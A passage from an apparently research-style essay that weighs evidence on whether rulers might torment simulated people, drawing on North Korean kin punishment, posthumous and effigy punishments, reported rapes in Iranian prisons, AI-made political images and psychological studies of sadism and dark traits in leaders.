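Children served the same indefinite sentences as adults, and a child born in a camp was a prisoner from birth. Kim Hye-sook told the commission that security agents arrested her at 13, on her way home from school, and took her to a camp that already held her whole family. She spent 28 years there. The guards warned prisoners that they would be executed for asking why they were there, and when her father did ask, they took him away and the family never saw him again. She came to blame her parents. She learned the reason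 only after her release, when a relative told her that her grandfather had fled to the South during the Korean War.

In some cases the supposed crime was knowing a secret. Kim Young-soon, a dancer, had a friend who was secretly living with Kim Jong-il, the founder's son and later his successor. In 1970 the security police sent her to the camp at Yodok with her parents and her four children, aged 3 to 10. Her parents and one of her sons died there.

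The Database Center for North Korean Human Rights, a non-governmental group, used its interviews with people who had fled the country to determine why 832 prisoners were in the camps. It found that 35.7% were there only because of a relative. A South Korean institute put the total camp population at 80,000 to 120,000 around the time of the inquiry. If the same proportion held throughout the camps, roughly 30,000 to 40,000 people were there only because of a relative, but the 832 are the prisoners whom escapees happened to know about and may not be typical.

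The commission also heard that the practice was declining. The scholar Andrei Lankov dates the change to the mid- or late 1990s, when the leadership reportedly told the security agencies to send families to the camps only in special circumstances. The families still at risk tended to be those of people in prominent cases, where the authorities wanted to warn the public or a particular group. In 2012, for example, the police broke up a ring that smuggled phones and radios near the Chinese border and arrested about 90 people, some of whom were only relatives of the suspects.

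*Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is the newest detailed UN account of family punishment. It draws on satellite images and interviews with 314 victims and witnesses. At least four camps were still operating. The state still imprisoned relatives, though reportedly less rigorously in recent years, and there were some accounts of it releasing children and grandchildren and shortening sentences. OHCHR describes its information on the camps as very limited, so the apparent easing could be real or could partly reflect how few people now get out to describe them.

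North Korea denies that the camps exist. In October 2026 its foreign ministry denounced a newer UN report and accused the UN Secretary-General of following "hostile forces", according to Jooheon Kim's *North Korea slams UN report on human rights abuses as ‘propaganda’* (2026). The apparent retreat from kin punishment does not seem to be part of a wider easing of repression. That month the UN's special rapporteur on the country addressed a General Assembly committee after reports that the authorities had increased their use of public executions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea’s Deepening Repression* (2026).

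### Relatives of exiles

Police in the home country cannot reach an exile, so the family is the obvious target. After one person escaped from North Korea in 2007, the state sent the person's parents to the Yodok prison camp, although they had played no part in the escape.

Other governments use milder forms of family punishment. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered a reward of HK$1 million for help in arresting Anna Kwok, a democracy activist living in the United States. At the end of April 2025 they arrested her father and one of her brothers, and charged her father with attempting to deal with her financial assets. A security law passed in 2024 had made it a crime for anyone to handle an "absconder's" money.

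The charge concerns something the father himself is supposed to have done, so on paper this is not kin punishment. But the law makes ordinary family dealings dangerous for the relatives of wanted people and gives exiles a reason to keep quiet or cut off contact. A government can therefore get much of the effect of *Sippenhaft* without claiming that anyone is guilty by birth.

### The legal ban and its limits

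International law forbids punishing people for what others have done, but the best-known ban is narrow. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 prohibits collective penalties, and Article 34 prohibits taking hostages. Both protect civilians who are in the power of a foreign state during a war or occupation. They prohibit an occupying army from jailing the families of resistance fighters, but they don't apply to a government that jails its own citizens' families in peacetime. The convention would not have covered the Stauffenberg children even if it had existed in 1944, because they were Germans in German custody.

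A protocol added in 1977 extends the ban on collective punishment to civil wars, but only those above a certain intensity in states that have accepted the protocol. In peacetime, the families have to rely on human rights law, which forbids arbitrary detention and guarantees a fair trial. The 2014 inquiry found that North Korea's leaders were committing crimes against humanity in the camps.

Enforcement is weaker still. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists hostage-taking as a war crime but does not list collective punishment. North Korea has not joined the court, so a prosecution would need the UN Security Council to refer the case. A UN press release of September 2025, carried in Scoop's *DPRK*, describes that referral as "long-delayed" and calls on the North Korean government to end guilt by association. In Germany, *Sippenhaft* was illegal under domestic law, but the regime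 ignored this.

### Deliberate harm without hatred

These cases give some support to the argument about cruel rulers. They show that punishment can extend well beyond the people a ruler has any reason to hate, to in-laws, infants and grandchildren. A ruler who applied the same rule to simulated people would not be limited to punishing enemies.

Punishments of families are much weaker evidence that rulers want suffering for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts only deliberate killings in its list of atrocities, because intentional harm reveals most about what people ultimately value. A massacre does reveal more about a ruler's wishes than a famine, but kin punishment is entirely deliberate, and much of it was still a means to something else. Officials can use it that way without hating the relatives they punish, including the children. The NKVD jailed wives partly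 to keep them quiet. The UN Human Rights Council's commission concluded that North Korea's camps exist to prevent any challenge to the leader, and that imprisoning families works so well because anyone who opposes him must be ready to sacrifice theirs.

The threat of punishment may be enough for a calculating ruler, as it was with Colonel Wilck, so such a ruler might announce a punishment simulation and never run one.

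North Korea is the hardest case to explain by deterrence alone. Punishing someone's grandchildren for decades, without telling them why, adds little to the fear that the original arrests created. A security service with a doctrine, a training course and fenced camps can keep people locked up out of routine, even without lasting hatred. In 1975 the police in the city of Nampo rounded up about 300 people, mostly as descendants of landowners and other "class enemies", and put them on a train to a camp. One of them was released when the camp closed in 2006, twelve years after Kim Il-sung died.

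## Punishing the dead, the absent and the image

People in power have often punished things that could not feel. They might therefore torment a simulated enemy even if it were only an unfeeling program representing someone long dead, though doing so might seem pointless.

Posthumous punishment is the punishment of a corpse. Execution in effigy is the punishment of a likeness, usually a dummy or a picture, in place of someone who has fled or died. Much more rarely, punishers have tried to harm a victim in an afterlife they believe in. Unlike people who punish a corpse or a dummy, they expect the victim to feel the punishment.

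### Formosus and Cromwell

Pope Formosus had been dead for about nine months when his second successor, Stephen VI, put him on trial in Rome in January 897. Stephen had the body dug up and brought to the Lateran basilica, where a deacon answered for it. The charges were perjury, taking the papacy illegally and presiding over more than one diocese. The court found Formosus guilty and declared his papacy void. Stephen's men mutilated the corpse, buried it again and then threw it into the Tiber.

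Some of this had a practical use. Voiding Formosus's papacy also voided the ordinations he had performed as pope, including Stephen's own as bishop of Anagni. If that appointment had never counted, nobody could accuse Stephen of moving improperly from one diocese to another, which was a charge he was bringing against Formosus. The verdict would also have pleased the dukes of Spoleto, who had sponsored Stephen and whose rival Formosus had supported. But a decree could have done all of this without putting a corpse on trial, and throwing the body in the river had no legal effect. The trial helped to bring Stephen down, and he was dead by August. In December Pope Theodore II annulled the verdict and reburied Formosus with honour.

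Oliver Cromwell, who had ruled England as Lord Protector after the execution of Charles I, died in 1658. When the monarchy returned two years later, Parliament ordered his body exhumed. On 30 January 1661, the anniversary of the king's death, executioners hanged it at Tyburn, London's usual place of execution, alongside the bodies of Henry Ireton and John Bradshaw, who had also helped condemn the king. They then cut off the heads, and the authorities put them on poles at Westminster Hall, where Cromwell's stayed for more than twenty years.

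The new government had living people to punish, and had executed ten men over the king's death the previous October. Cromwell was the most famous of the king's enemies, but he had died in bed and been given a state funeral. Hanging his corpse publicly disgraced a man who had been buried with honour. The diarist Samuel Pepys, who worked for the new regime, was troubled that so brave a man should suffer such dishonour, so he thought Cromwell could still be dishonoured, though plainly not that he would feel it.

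Some Christians thought dismemberment could hurt the dead, because they believed that only a body buried whole could rise on Judgement Day. Someone who believed this might cut up a corpse to harm the dead person. But the date and places chosen in 1661 suggest a simpler purpose, which was to show Londoners the punishment.

### Burning someone who isn't there

The Spanish Inquisition regularly sentenced people it could not catch. Pedro de Almazán escaped after conspiring against Pedro de Arbués, an inquisitor assassinated in Saragossa in 1485. On 25 January 1487 the authorities burned a likeness of Almazán in the city, and burned his wife Isabella and two of his brothers alive.

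Nobody involved can have thought that the fire hurt Almazán. But even when the convict was missing or dead, a conviction allowed the Crown to confiscate the estate, and the law barred a heretic's children and grandchildren from many offices and professions. Burning the effigy also made the sentence public at a ceremony, the auto-da-fé, where the audience would otherwise have seen that one of the plotters had got away. The tribunal burned the condemned in person when it could, and the treatment of Almazán's family suggests that it regarded the effigy as second best.

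### The reports from Iran's prisons

The best-known modern claim about punishment beyond death comes from Iran in the 1980s. Former prisoners report that guards forced virgins sentenced to death into "temporary marriages" (fixed-term contracts) and raped them before execution, because the guards believed a woman who died a virgin would go to paradise. Writing on future suffering has repeated a stronger version, in which senior officials ordered the rapes for that reason. The rapes, the motive and the order are separate claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

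Mass arrests began on 20 June 1981, and executions started almost at once. Many of the prisoners were teenage girls. Most supported either the People's Mojahedin, an Islamic leftist movement that took up arms against the government, or one of several communist groups.

An early printed account, Ralph Joseph's *Inside Ayatollah Khomeini's prisons*, appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in September 1982. Joseph, a journalist, had spent 17 days in detention in Iran in 1980 but relied largely on a book published by the Mojahedin. He retold the story of a mother who paid for the return of her daughter's body and learned from a medical examination that her daughter had been raped. The mother complained to Ayatollah Hossein-Ali Montazeri, later the designated successor to Iran's supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini. Montazeri supposedly answered, with no mention of paradise, that executing a virgin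 was not "decent" in religious terms, so the guards had to make sure she wasn't one.

By August 1983 the story was common enough that the chief prosecutor in Shiraz denied it at a press conference. Human rights investigators were cautious. A report to the United Nations (1987) recorded former prisoner Mina Vatani's allegation that she had seen 70 people executed at Tehran's Evin prison in early 1982, including women who had been raped first. The summary of her testimony gives no motive for the rapes. In the same year Amnesty International noted "well-publicized reports" of forced marriages and rapes on the eve of execution, and of guards who took the bride money to the family afterwards. It said it had been unable to substantiate them, but that many prisoners believed them and feared the same treatment. In 1990 Amnesty International warned that exile groups exaggerated some of their allegations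 for political reasons, though it found their information persuasive where other sources matched it.

The most thorough study, Shadi Sadr and Shadi Amin's *Crime and Impunity* (2012), produced for the campaign group Justice for Iran, drew on interviews with 77 former prisoners and 18 other informants. Most of the former prisoners were certain that a fatwa, a religious ruling, had called for the rapes. Sadr and Amin could not find one, but they found a passage in Montazeri's memoirs, published in 2000, that contradicts the words the Mojahedin book attributed to him. Montazeri writes that he asked Khomeini to stop the execution of girls, that Khomeini agreed, and that he told judges and prison officials about this. Some of them, he writes, then pretended he had told them to marry the girls off first and execute them afterwards.

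If Montazeri is right, the guards who did this were getting around a ban on executing "girls", which they took to mean virgins. The preface to the *Finding of the Truth Commission* of the Iran Tribunal, an unofficial people's tribunal, gives a similar explanation. A guard with that motive would care about his own standing with his superiors or with God, not about the prisoner's fate after death.

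The evidence for the paradise motive is what prisoners remember officials telling them. Parvaneh Aref, who was arrested at 17, told Sadr and Amin about a speech at Evin in late 1981 by Asadollah Lajevardi, Tehran's revolutionary prosecutor. She recalled that he called the prisoners war captives and mocked any girl who expected to die a virgin and go to heaven. Simin Behrouzi, who was held in Shiraz, remembered clerics and officials making the same argument in sermons. Aref belonged to a small leftist group, not the Mojahedin, so her account isn't simply Mojahedin propaganda. But Sadr and Amin collected these memories some thirty years later, when the story had long been in circulation. Lajevardi was also trying to frighten the prisoners, and he could have made the threat without believing the theology.

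Other prisoners heard other justifications for rape. Several recalled interrogators saying that captured women were the property of the victors, a claim that does not depend on any belief about the afterlife.

Most accounts of individual cases are second-hand. Over two days in December 1981, the authorities announced the executions of ten women in Mashhad, including Mitra and Mandana Mojaverian, cousins in their late teens. Mitra's sister says that a Revolutionary Guard car came to the family's door a few days later with flowers and sweets for the girls' "marriage". She learned this only years afterwards from a relative, who had thrown the gifts away. In another Mashhad case, an acquaintance of the mother told Sadr and Amin that the mother had found a message on her daughter's body saying that the daughter had been raped.

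Retelling has also made the numbers unreliable. The UN's special rapporteur on Iran, Javaid Rehman (2024), in *“Atrocity Crimes” and grave violations of human rights*, printed the statement of a witness who lost a sister and a cousin in Mashhad at that time. The witness said guards raped and executed 500 women there in one night. The incomplete list that Sadr and Amin used has 322 women executed for political reasons nationwide in 1981. Rehman wrote only that he had "received reports" of rape before execution, and his main source was Sadr and Amin's work. The Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *Surviving Rape in Iran’s Prisons* (2011) says there is no reliable estimate of how many prisoners were raped by guards. It attributes the belief about heaven to the guards, not to an order from above.

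People online have since treated a widely shared quotation, that virgins "must be raped before execution", as the missing order. Snopes (2022) traced the quotation to a 2015 article by the women's committee of an exile coalition dominated by the Mojahedin. The article presented an extract from Montazeri's memoirs in which he describes trying to keep the girls alive.

Some support comes from a former official. According to IranWire, Hussein Mortazavi Zanjani, who ran Evin prison in 1987 and 1988, said in an online discussion in 2023 that virgins had to marry guards before their execution. The article first gives paradise as the reason, but then attributes that belief to former prisoners. Some former prisoners thought his remarks were full of contradictions.

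An official denial from 2013 has two weaknesses. The supreme leader's representatives in the universities argued that Islam forbids forced temporary marriage, so guards who cared enough about Islam to avoid executing virgins could not have forced them into such marriages (Justice for Iran, 2013). This assumes that guards follow their religion consistently. It also addresses only the supposed ban on executing virgins, not the paradise motive.

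Rape in the prisons is well attested, including in a 1986 letter from Montazeri to Khomeini. Forced "marriages" probably took place before some executions, since many prisoners in different cities described them, but nobody knows how many there were. Some officials probably talked about keeping women out of paradise, but it is uncertain whether any of them acted for that reason, and no order to do so has come to light.

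### Enemies punished on screen

In January 2022 the website of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, published an animation about revenge for Qassem Soleimani, the general the United States had killed two years earlier on Donald Trump's orders. In the animation, a robot gets into Trump's golf course in Florida and a drone closes in on him as he plays. Twitter suspended an account that shared it.

The animation was a threat, and a promise of revenge to supporters. It does not seem to have been a substitute for revenge. That August, American prosecutors charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, probably in retaliation for Soleimani's death.

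Generative AI has made such pictures almost free, and elected politicians use them too. In July 2025 President Trump posted an AI-made video in which agents arrest Barack Obama in the Oval Office and Obama sits in a cell in an orange jumpsuit. That October he posted another, in which he wears a crown and drops brown sludge on protesters from a fighter jet. The press office of California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, replied in kind in December, showing Trump and two of his senior officials in handcuffs.

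These videos are crude mockery, and nobody was supposed to mistake them for news. A photograph that the White House published in January 2026 is more relevant. It showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, an activist whom federal agents had arrested after a protest in a Minnesota church, apparently sobbing. The homeland security secretary had already posted the original, in which her face was calm, and someone had since added the tears. The government had her in custody, and for the post it mattered that she looked distressed, whether or not she was.

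### A message to the living, or a wish to reach the enemy

These punishments may have been meant for an audience. Stephen VI had an assembly of clergy, the Inquisition and the English Parliament had crowds, and modern politicians have followers. If so, a likeness is good enough, because spectators respond to what they see. Punishment simulations would then be rather unlikely, since a convincing video of a suffering prisoner costs less to make than a simulation in which the prisoner really suffers.

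The other reading is that the punisher wants to punish the actual person and settles for whatever is left. This helps explain why Stephen's men threw Formosus in the river after the court had already given Stephen everything he could use. If this reading is right, the corpse and the dummy were poor substitutes because they felt nothing. A copy that could suffer, and that knew who was punishing it and why, would seem to solve that problem, provided the ruler accepted the copy as the enemy.

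The first reading explains more of the evidence. Every corpse, effigy and image described above was on display, and none of the people responsible is known to have kept punishing a likeness once nobody could see it. Even in Iran, the threats reached other prisoners and the sweets reached the families. The lack of private cases is partly due to what evidence survives, because a ruler who slashed a portrait in private would leave no trace for historians.

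The best support for the second reading also comes from Iran. Sadr and Amin think that the authorities stopped informing families after some reacted violently. If the rapes continued after that, they cannot have been meant only as a message to the families, although guards had motives for rape that had nothing to do with the afterlife. If even a few guards meant what prisoners remember them saying about paradise, they were trying to make an enemy suffer after death, where no living person could watch.

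## Sadism and other dark traits in rulers

It is hard to tell from a regime's crimes whether its ruler enjoyed them, so some psychologists have tried to measure rulers' personalities. Their results are the most direct evidence on the argument's second premise, that people who want others to suffer reach supreme power more often than they would by chance. Researchers have rough figures for sadism in the general population but very few for rulers.

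### The four traits and the Dark Factor

Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of other people with a readiness to manipulate them to achieve ambitious goals. Narcissism involves self-importance, entitlement and usually a craving for admiration. Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy and guilt, along with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Sadism is pleasure in causing or watching other people's suffering.

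These traits lead to cruelty in different ways. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) summarises earlier research showing that psychopaths mostly hurt people to get something, narcissists attack when someone threatens their ego, and Machiavellians hold back if they might face retaliation. For sadists, the suffering itself is the reward. Sadism is therefore the trait most likely to make a ruler want a punishment simulation that served no other purpose, though a narcissist who felt humiliated might want one too.

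Dark traits vary by degree, so the number of people counted as "psychopaths" depends on the cutoff and test researchers use. *What is malevolence?*, an online essay about dark traits and the long-term future, cites a meta-analysis of 16 samples of adults, mostly in Western countries. The meta-analysis estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% across all the tests, but only 1.2% on a well-known checklist that gives heavy weight to criminal behaviour.

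People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In 2018 Moshagen and colleagues proposed that all of these traits share a common factor, which they called the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They modelled it on g, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. D is a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, while holding beliefs that justify doing so.

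D summarises correlations among the traits, but the traits are not interchangeable. A ruler can be extremely manipulative without enjoying anyone's pain. In the experiments by Buckels and colleagues, sadism correlated weakly to moderately with the other three traits, so a high psychopathy score is only weak evidence of sadism.

More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a 16-question test of D. Nearly 17% of them agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Someone who agrees may be thinking of one person who abused them, which would be vengefulness rather than a general enjoyment of others' suffering, so the result does not mean that 17% of people are sadists.

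### An experiment on everyday sadism

Because questionnaires record only what people are willing to admit, Buckels and colleagues tested whether people who admit to enjoying cruelty would also go to some trouble to be cruel. They had 71 psychology students play a computer game against a fictitious opponent who was supposedly in another room. Whoever pressed a button faster won the round and could play a burst of white noise to the loser, for up to five seconds and at a volume the winner had chosen in advance. The program let each student win six of the eight rounds and always set the opponent's noise level to zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate against.

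Before they could hurt the opponent with the noise, 39 of the students had to count how often a particular letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text. They could skip both the counting and the noise whenever they liked. The researchers recorded how many times each student did this boring task to hurt a stranger who had done nothing to them.

When playing the noise took no effort, students who scored high on sadism, psychopathy or narcissism tended to play it louder and longer. When it took effort, only sadism clearly predicted who would still play it, with a correlation of 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. But once the researchers accounted for the other dark traits and gender, the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If sadism made no difference, chance would produce a link at least that strong about 8 times in 100.

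A separate experiment with 71 students gave a similar result. The students chose between cleaning toilets, enduring ice water, killing live pill bugs in a modified coffee grinder and helping someone else kill them. The bugs had names, including Muffin and Tootsie, and a hidden barrier kept them from the blades. About 27% chose to kill the bugs themselves. A sadism score one standard deviation higher went with roughly double the odds of making a crueller choice. Among students with high sadism scores, those who chose to kill bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose something else.

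The noise experiment tested whether people would go to a little trouble to hurt a stranger for no benefit. A ruler who used expensive computers to torment a defeated enemy would be doing the same thing on a vastly larger scale. The comparison is loose because a few seconds of loud noise is not torture, and the samples were small. But the experiment supports the idea that some people want to cause suffering even when it gets them nothing else. *What is malevolence?* also cites experimental evidence that sadists care whether the victim is really suffering and not just appearing to. If that is true of rulers, a fake video of an enemy in pain would not satisfy a sadistic ruler.

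### How informants rated three dictators

No ruler is known to have taken part in an experiment like this, so psychologists have had to ask other people about rulers. *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) compared ratings of the three dictators on the same 225-item questionnaire, which covers 14 personality disorders. The ratings of Hitler came from *Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007).

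| Ruler | Who rated him | Agreement between raters (1 = perfect) | Sadism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | Five academic historians | 0.72 | 75.9 |
| Saddam Hussein | Eleven Iraqis who had known him for a median of 24 years | 0.57 | 81.0 |
| Kim Jong-il | One South Korean psychiatrist | Not applicable | 81.1 |

These are T scores, on which the average is 50 and each standard deviation is 10 points. Hitler's score is about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the other two are about 3.1. If sadism scores follow a bell curve, roughly one person in 200 would score as high as Hitler and one in 1,000 as high as Saddam or Kim. These proportions are rough, because scores for an unusual trait may well not follow a bell curve.

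The ratings of Saddam are the most valuable because the raters knew him personally, although people who had left Iraq may have had reasons to hate him. The rating of Kim is the weakest because it came from a single informant. Coolidge and Segal say that this informant may have been biased and advise interpreting the result cautiously.

It is also unclear how much the scores reflect pleasure in cruelty. The questionnaire measures sadistic personality disorder, a diagnosis that American psychiatrists listed provisionally in 1987 and later dropped. Its criteria included humiliating people, controlling them through fear, and being amused by their suffering. A dictator could therefore score high by ruling through terror, even if he took no pleasure in it.

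The rest of the results suggest that the raters' general disapproval raised every score. All three men scored above average on all 14 disorders, including ones that seem to have little to do with tyranny, such as dependent personality disorder. Saddam scored highest on psychotic thinking, rather than sadism. His score of 89.9, or four standard deviations above average, is hard to reconcile with his more than two decades in power. People with one personality disorder often have others, which may account for part of the pattern, but raters who think someone is a monster are also likely to mark him high on everything.

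Fiala and colleagues used a shorter version of the questionnaire to have 219 American voters rate Donald Trump after the 2016 election. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hillary Clinton's voters put him in the 99th percentile for sadistic personality disorder, and his own voters put him in the 98th. On a bell curve, the 98th percentile is a T score of about 70 or 71, about five points below the historians' score for Hitler. Trump's supporters probably did not see him as nearly as cruel as Hitler. They may have been rating a combative public manner, which the questionnaire does not seem to distinguish well from pleasure in suffering.

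### Elected strongmen

Smith and colleagues found 40 English-language studies since 2002 that measured dark traits in real politicians. Half covered only the United States, and nearly half included findings about Trump. Only five measured sadism. Three were about the dictators above, and two were about Trump, one of which compared him with Joe Biden. The review therefore contains measurements of sadism in only five national leaders, all of whom researchers picked because they were famous, so it can't be used to estimate how common sadism is among rulers.

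Studies of the other three traits are much larger. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections worldwide between 2016 and 2019. After each election, scholars of that country's politics rated the candidates by questionnaire, with an average of 6.3 scholars per candidate. Nai and Toros themselves selected 14 right-wing leaders whom the media and political observers often called autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Narendra Modi and Trump, and compared them with the other 143 candidates.

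The 14 scored higher on all three traits. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 3.05 for psychopathy, against 2.15 for the others. The averages for narcissism were 3.39 and 2.77, and for Machiavellianism 2.83 and 2.18. Nai and Toros put these gaps at 0.51 to 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula assumes two groups of equal size. With groups of 14 and 143, the standard calculation gives about 0.9 to 1.2.

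Part of the difference is due to political orientation. When Nai and Toros compared the 14 only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy fell from 0.90 points to 0.50, and the gap in Machiavellianism was no longer clearly significant. The scholars leaned slightly to the left on average, which may have affected how they saw right-wing politicians. Only about a fifth of those contacted replied, and the questionnaire had just two items for each dark trait.

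The study also covered only candidates in competitive elections, so it excluded the people who matter most to the argument about punishment simulations, the leaders of countries such as China and North Korea. It provides fairly good evidence that experts see elected strongmen as more callous and self-important than their rivals, but it did not measure sadism, so it doesn't show whether any of them enjoys other people's suffering.

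### Judging character from crimes

A deeper problem with all these ratings is that the raters knew what the leaders had done. If a historian rates Hitler as sadistic because of the atrocities he ordered, that rating cannot explain why he ordered them. The rating may also rest on doubtful stories, such as Albert Speer's claim about the film of the July plotters' hangings.

To avoid this problem, someone would have to rate future leaders before they gained power and then wait to see how they behaved. The Iraqis who rated Saddam had known him for a long time, but they completed the questionnaire with his whole career in mind. Nai and Toros had a milder version of this problem. They kept the word "autocrat" out of the questionnaire, but the scholars who rated the 14 leaders read the news that had given those leaders their reputations.

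Political loyalty also distorts ratings of living politicians. In another study covered by Smith and colleagues, strong Democrats rated Trump 6.5 on average for Machiavellianism, while strong Republicans rated him 3.8. Using experts might reduce this bias, but they have political opinions too.

Raters who have never met a leader must also rely mostly on his public image, which could be an act. Evidence from Saddam's Iraq is somewhat reassuring. According to PsyPost, the researchers Dyson and Raleigh compared Saddam's public and private statements and found that he came across as much the same political actor most of the time. But they studied his political beliefs, and a dictator could be open about those while hiding what he enjoys. They also warn that knowing someone's worldview is very different from predicting a particular act.

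### Do dark traits help people rise?

Althaus and Baumann name ten dictators who they think clearly had strong malevolent traits, including Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot, and say that there were many others. Chance alone might produce about ten. If 2,000 people led a country over the past century, and one person in 200 is as sadistic as the historians judged Hitler to be, about ten of those leaders would have been that sadistic even if sadism had no effect on who gained power. Both figures are guesses, and the ten dictators were chosen for dark traits in general rather than sadism specifically, but a list would have to be much longer than this to show that sadists are overrepresented among rulers.

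There is better evidence that other dark traits help people gain power. Psychopathy seems to affect 12.9% of people in certain professional groups, including managers and executives, compared with 4.5% of adults in general. *What is malevolence?* also cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students did, on a scale from 1 to 5. Students are not an ideal comparison group for politicians, but the candidates were describing themselves and had an obvious reason to make themselves look better.

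Dark traits may even help candidates win votes. In an analysis of the same international expert ratings that Nai and Toros used, each additional point of psychopathy was associated with a 6% larger share of the vote. But the experts rated the candidates after the election, and knowing who had won may have influenced their ratings.

There is much less evidence about sadism itself. Some studies have linked it to a desire for dominance and status, but this may be because sadists often have other dark traits. Sadists could still be overrepresented among rulers, even if sadism itself doesn't help them gain power. This would happen if the people who rise are unusually narcissistic and psychopathic, and such people are somewhat more likely to be sadists. The correlations between these traits and sadism are low to moderate, so the effect would probably be modest.

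How likely a ruler is to have dark traits also depends on how they came to power. Althaus and Baumann suggest that in violent and unstable times, people unwilling to murder and betray others are at a serious disadvantage. A hereditary ruler, by contrast, should be about as likely to have dark traits as anyone else. Kim Jong-il took over from his father, so even if the psychiatrist's rating was accurate, it is poor evidence that sadism helps people win power.

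A ruler may also become crueller after taking power. The political scientist Betty Glad (2002) argued in *Why tyrants go too far* that absolute power makes malignant narcissists worse. These people combine extreme narcissism with paranoia, antisocial behaviour and a sadism that does not trouble them. While such a person is still competing for power, rivals and practical obstacles keep his fantasies in check. Once nobody can stop him, he begins to act on them. He behaves more erratically and makes more enemies, which makes him more paranoid.

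Glad's account is a theory based on a few tyrants, and it has the same circularity as the ratings. But if she is right, a measurement taken late in a dictator's life overstates how cruel he was when he took power. That weakens the second premise as stated but does not much weaken the overall argument, because a ruler who became a sadist after ten years in office would be as dangerous as one who had always been one.

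### Does a ruler's character change what happens?

Even if cruel people do reach the top, their character might make little difference. The usual objection is that atrocities come mainly from institutions, ideologies and crises. A collapsing state with no rule of law makes mass killing more likely and makes it easier for ruthless people to take over. Cruel rulers and atrocities would then tend to appear together even if neither caused the other.

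In *Do leaders matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken separated the effect of leaders from that of their circumstances by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths normally has nothing to do with the state of the country. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, which suggests that leaders affect it. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders faced fewer constraints.

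This is good evidence that it matters who leads an autocracy. Jones and Olken measured economic growth and policy rather than torture, so it is not evidence about cruelty. It also doesn't show that personality was responsible, since leaders may also differ in competence, beliefs or allies.

Althaus and Baumann compare Stalin with Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who inherited his party and broadly shared his ideology but did far less harm. Circumstances had changed by then, and Khrushchev had seen how dangerous the Terror was for senior officials like himself. But the comparison still counts against the idea that the Soviet system made Stalin's crimes inevitable.

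There is also some evidence that personality affects the use of force in democracies. Smith and colleagues describe research by Harden in which American presidents whom experts rated as more narcissistic were more likely to start conflicts with other states without support from allies. The three highest-rated of the 19 presidents, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, accounted for about half of the conflicts. Again, the experts knew about these conflicts when they rated the presidents.

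Nixon's presidency also shows how much institutions can restrain a leader. Whatever his personality, he could not have his opponents shot, and he resigned when Congress was about to remove him. The limits on a leader probably matter more than the leader's character in a working democracy, but character has more influence on events in a dictatorship, as the results on economic growth suggest. Punishment simulations would need a ruler whom nobody could restrain, so the objection about institutions is weakest in the case the argument describes. The objection is still a good reason to think that preserving institutions would do more to prevent that case than trying to identify sadists.

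### Screening people who seek power

Althaus and Baumann nonetheless propose developing tests for malevolence that people cannot cheat. They compare these to security clearances, for which governments interview an applicant's former partners and colleagues and sometimes use a polygraph. They argue that if people had screened political leaders with a trusted test, everyone could have known that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, and the three would have been much less likely to gain power. This assumes that supporters would have cared, but Althaus and Baumann also raise the "frightening possibility" that some voters want a leader who is at least moderately malevolent.

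Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if malevolent people were rare. Suppose 10,000 people are being considered for powerful positions and 1% of them are malevolent. A test that catches 80% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not malevolent | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
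| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 people flagged, or about 7.5%, would be malevolent, so the test would be nearly useless as a diagnosis. It could still be useful for choosing people if there were plenty of good candidates, because about one in 450 of those who passed would be malevolent, compared with one in 100 of everyone tested.

The results depend heavily on how common malevolence is. If 10% of the candidates were malevolent, the same test would flag 1,700 people, and nearly half of them (800) would be malevolent. A test would work better for jobs that attract many malevolent people, but nobody knows which jobs those are or how many such people apply.

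The bigger problem is that the 20 malevolent people who passed would probably include the most calculating of the 100. Most existing tests rely on interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person who wants power can lie. Asking former colleagues would help, unless the candidate had charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would have to develop them using people already known to be malevolent. Those are mostly people who got caught, and they may differ from someone capable of running a government.

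Governments could also use such tests against their opponents. Althaus and Baumann warn that officials might falsely label political rivals as psychopaths. Officials would not even have to falsify the results, because the test in the example flags 990 harmless people, and they could publish such genuine results selectively. Psychiatric labels played a part in the 1964 American presidential election, when the magazine *Fact* published psychiatrists' opinions of the candidate Barry Goldwater. None of them had examined him, yet they described him as having "megalomaniacal, grandiose omnipotence". The American Psychiatric Association responded by adopting the Goldwater Rule, which forbids its members to comment publicly on anyone's mental health unless they have examined the person and have the person's consent.

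Screening could work only before someone took power, and only in a country where candidates had to accept the result. A ruler already in power could refuse the test, or order everyone else to take it and use the results to decide whom to remove.

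## Vengeance and fanatical hatred

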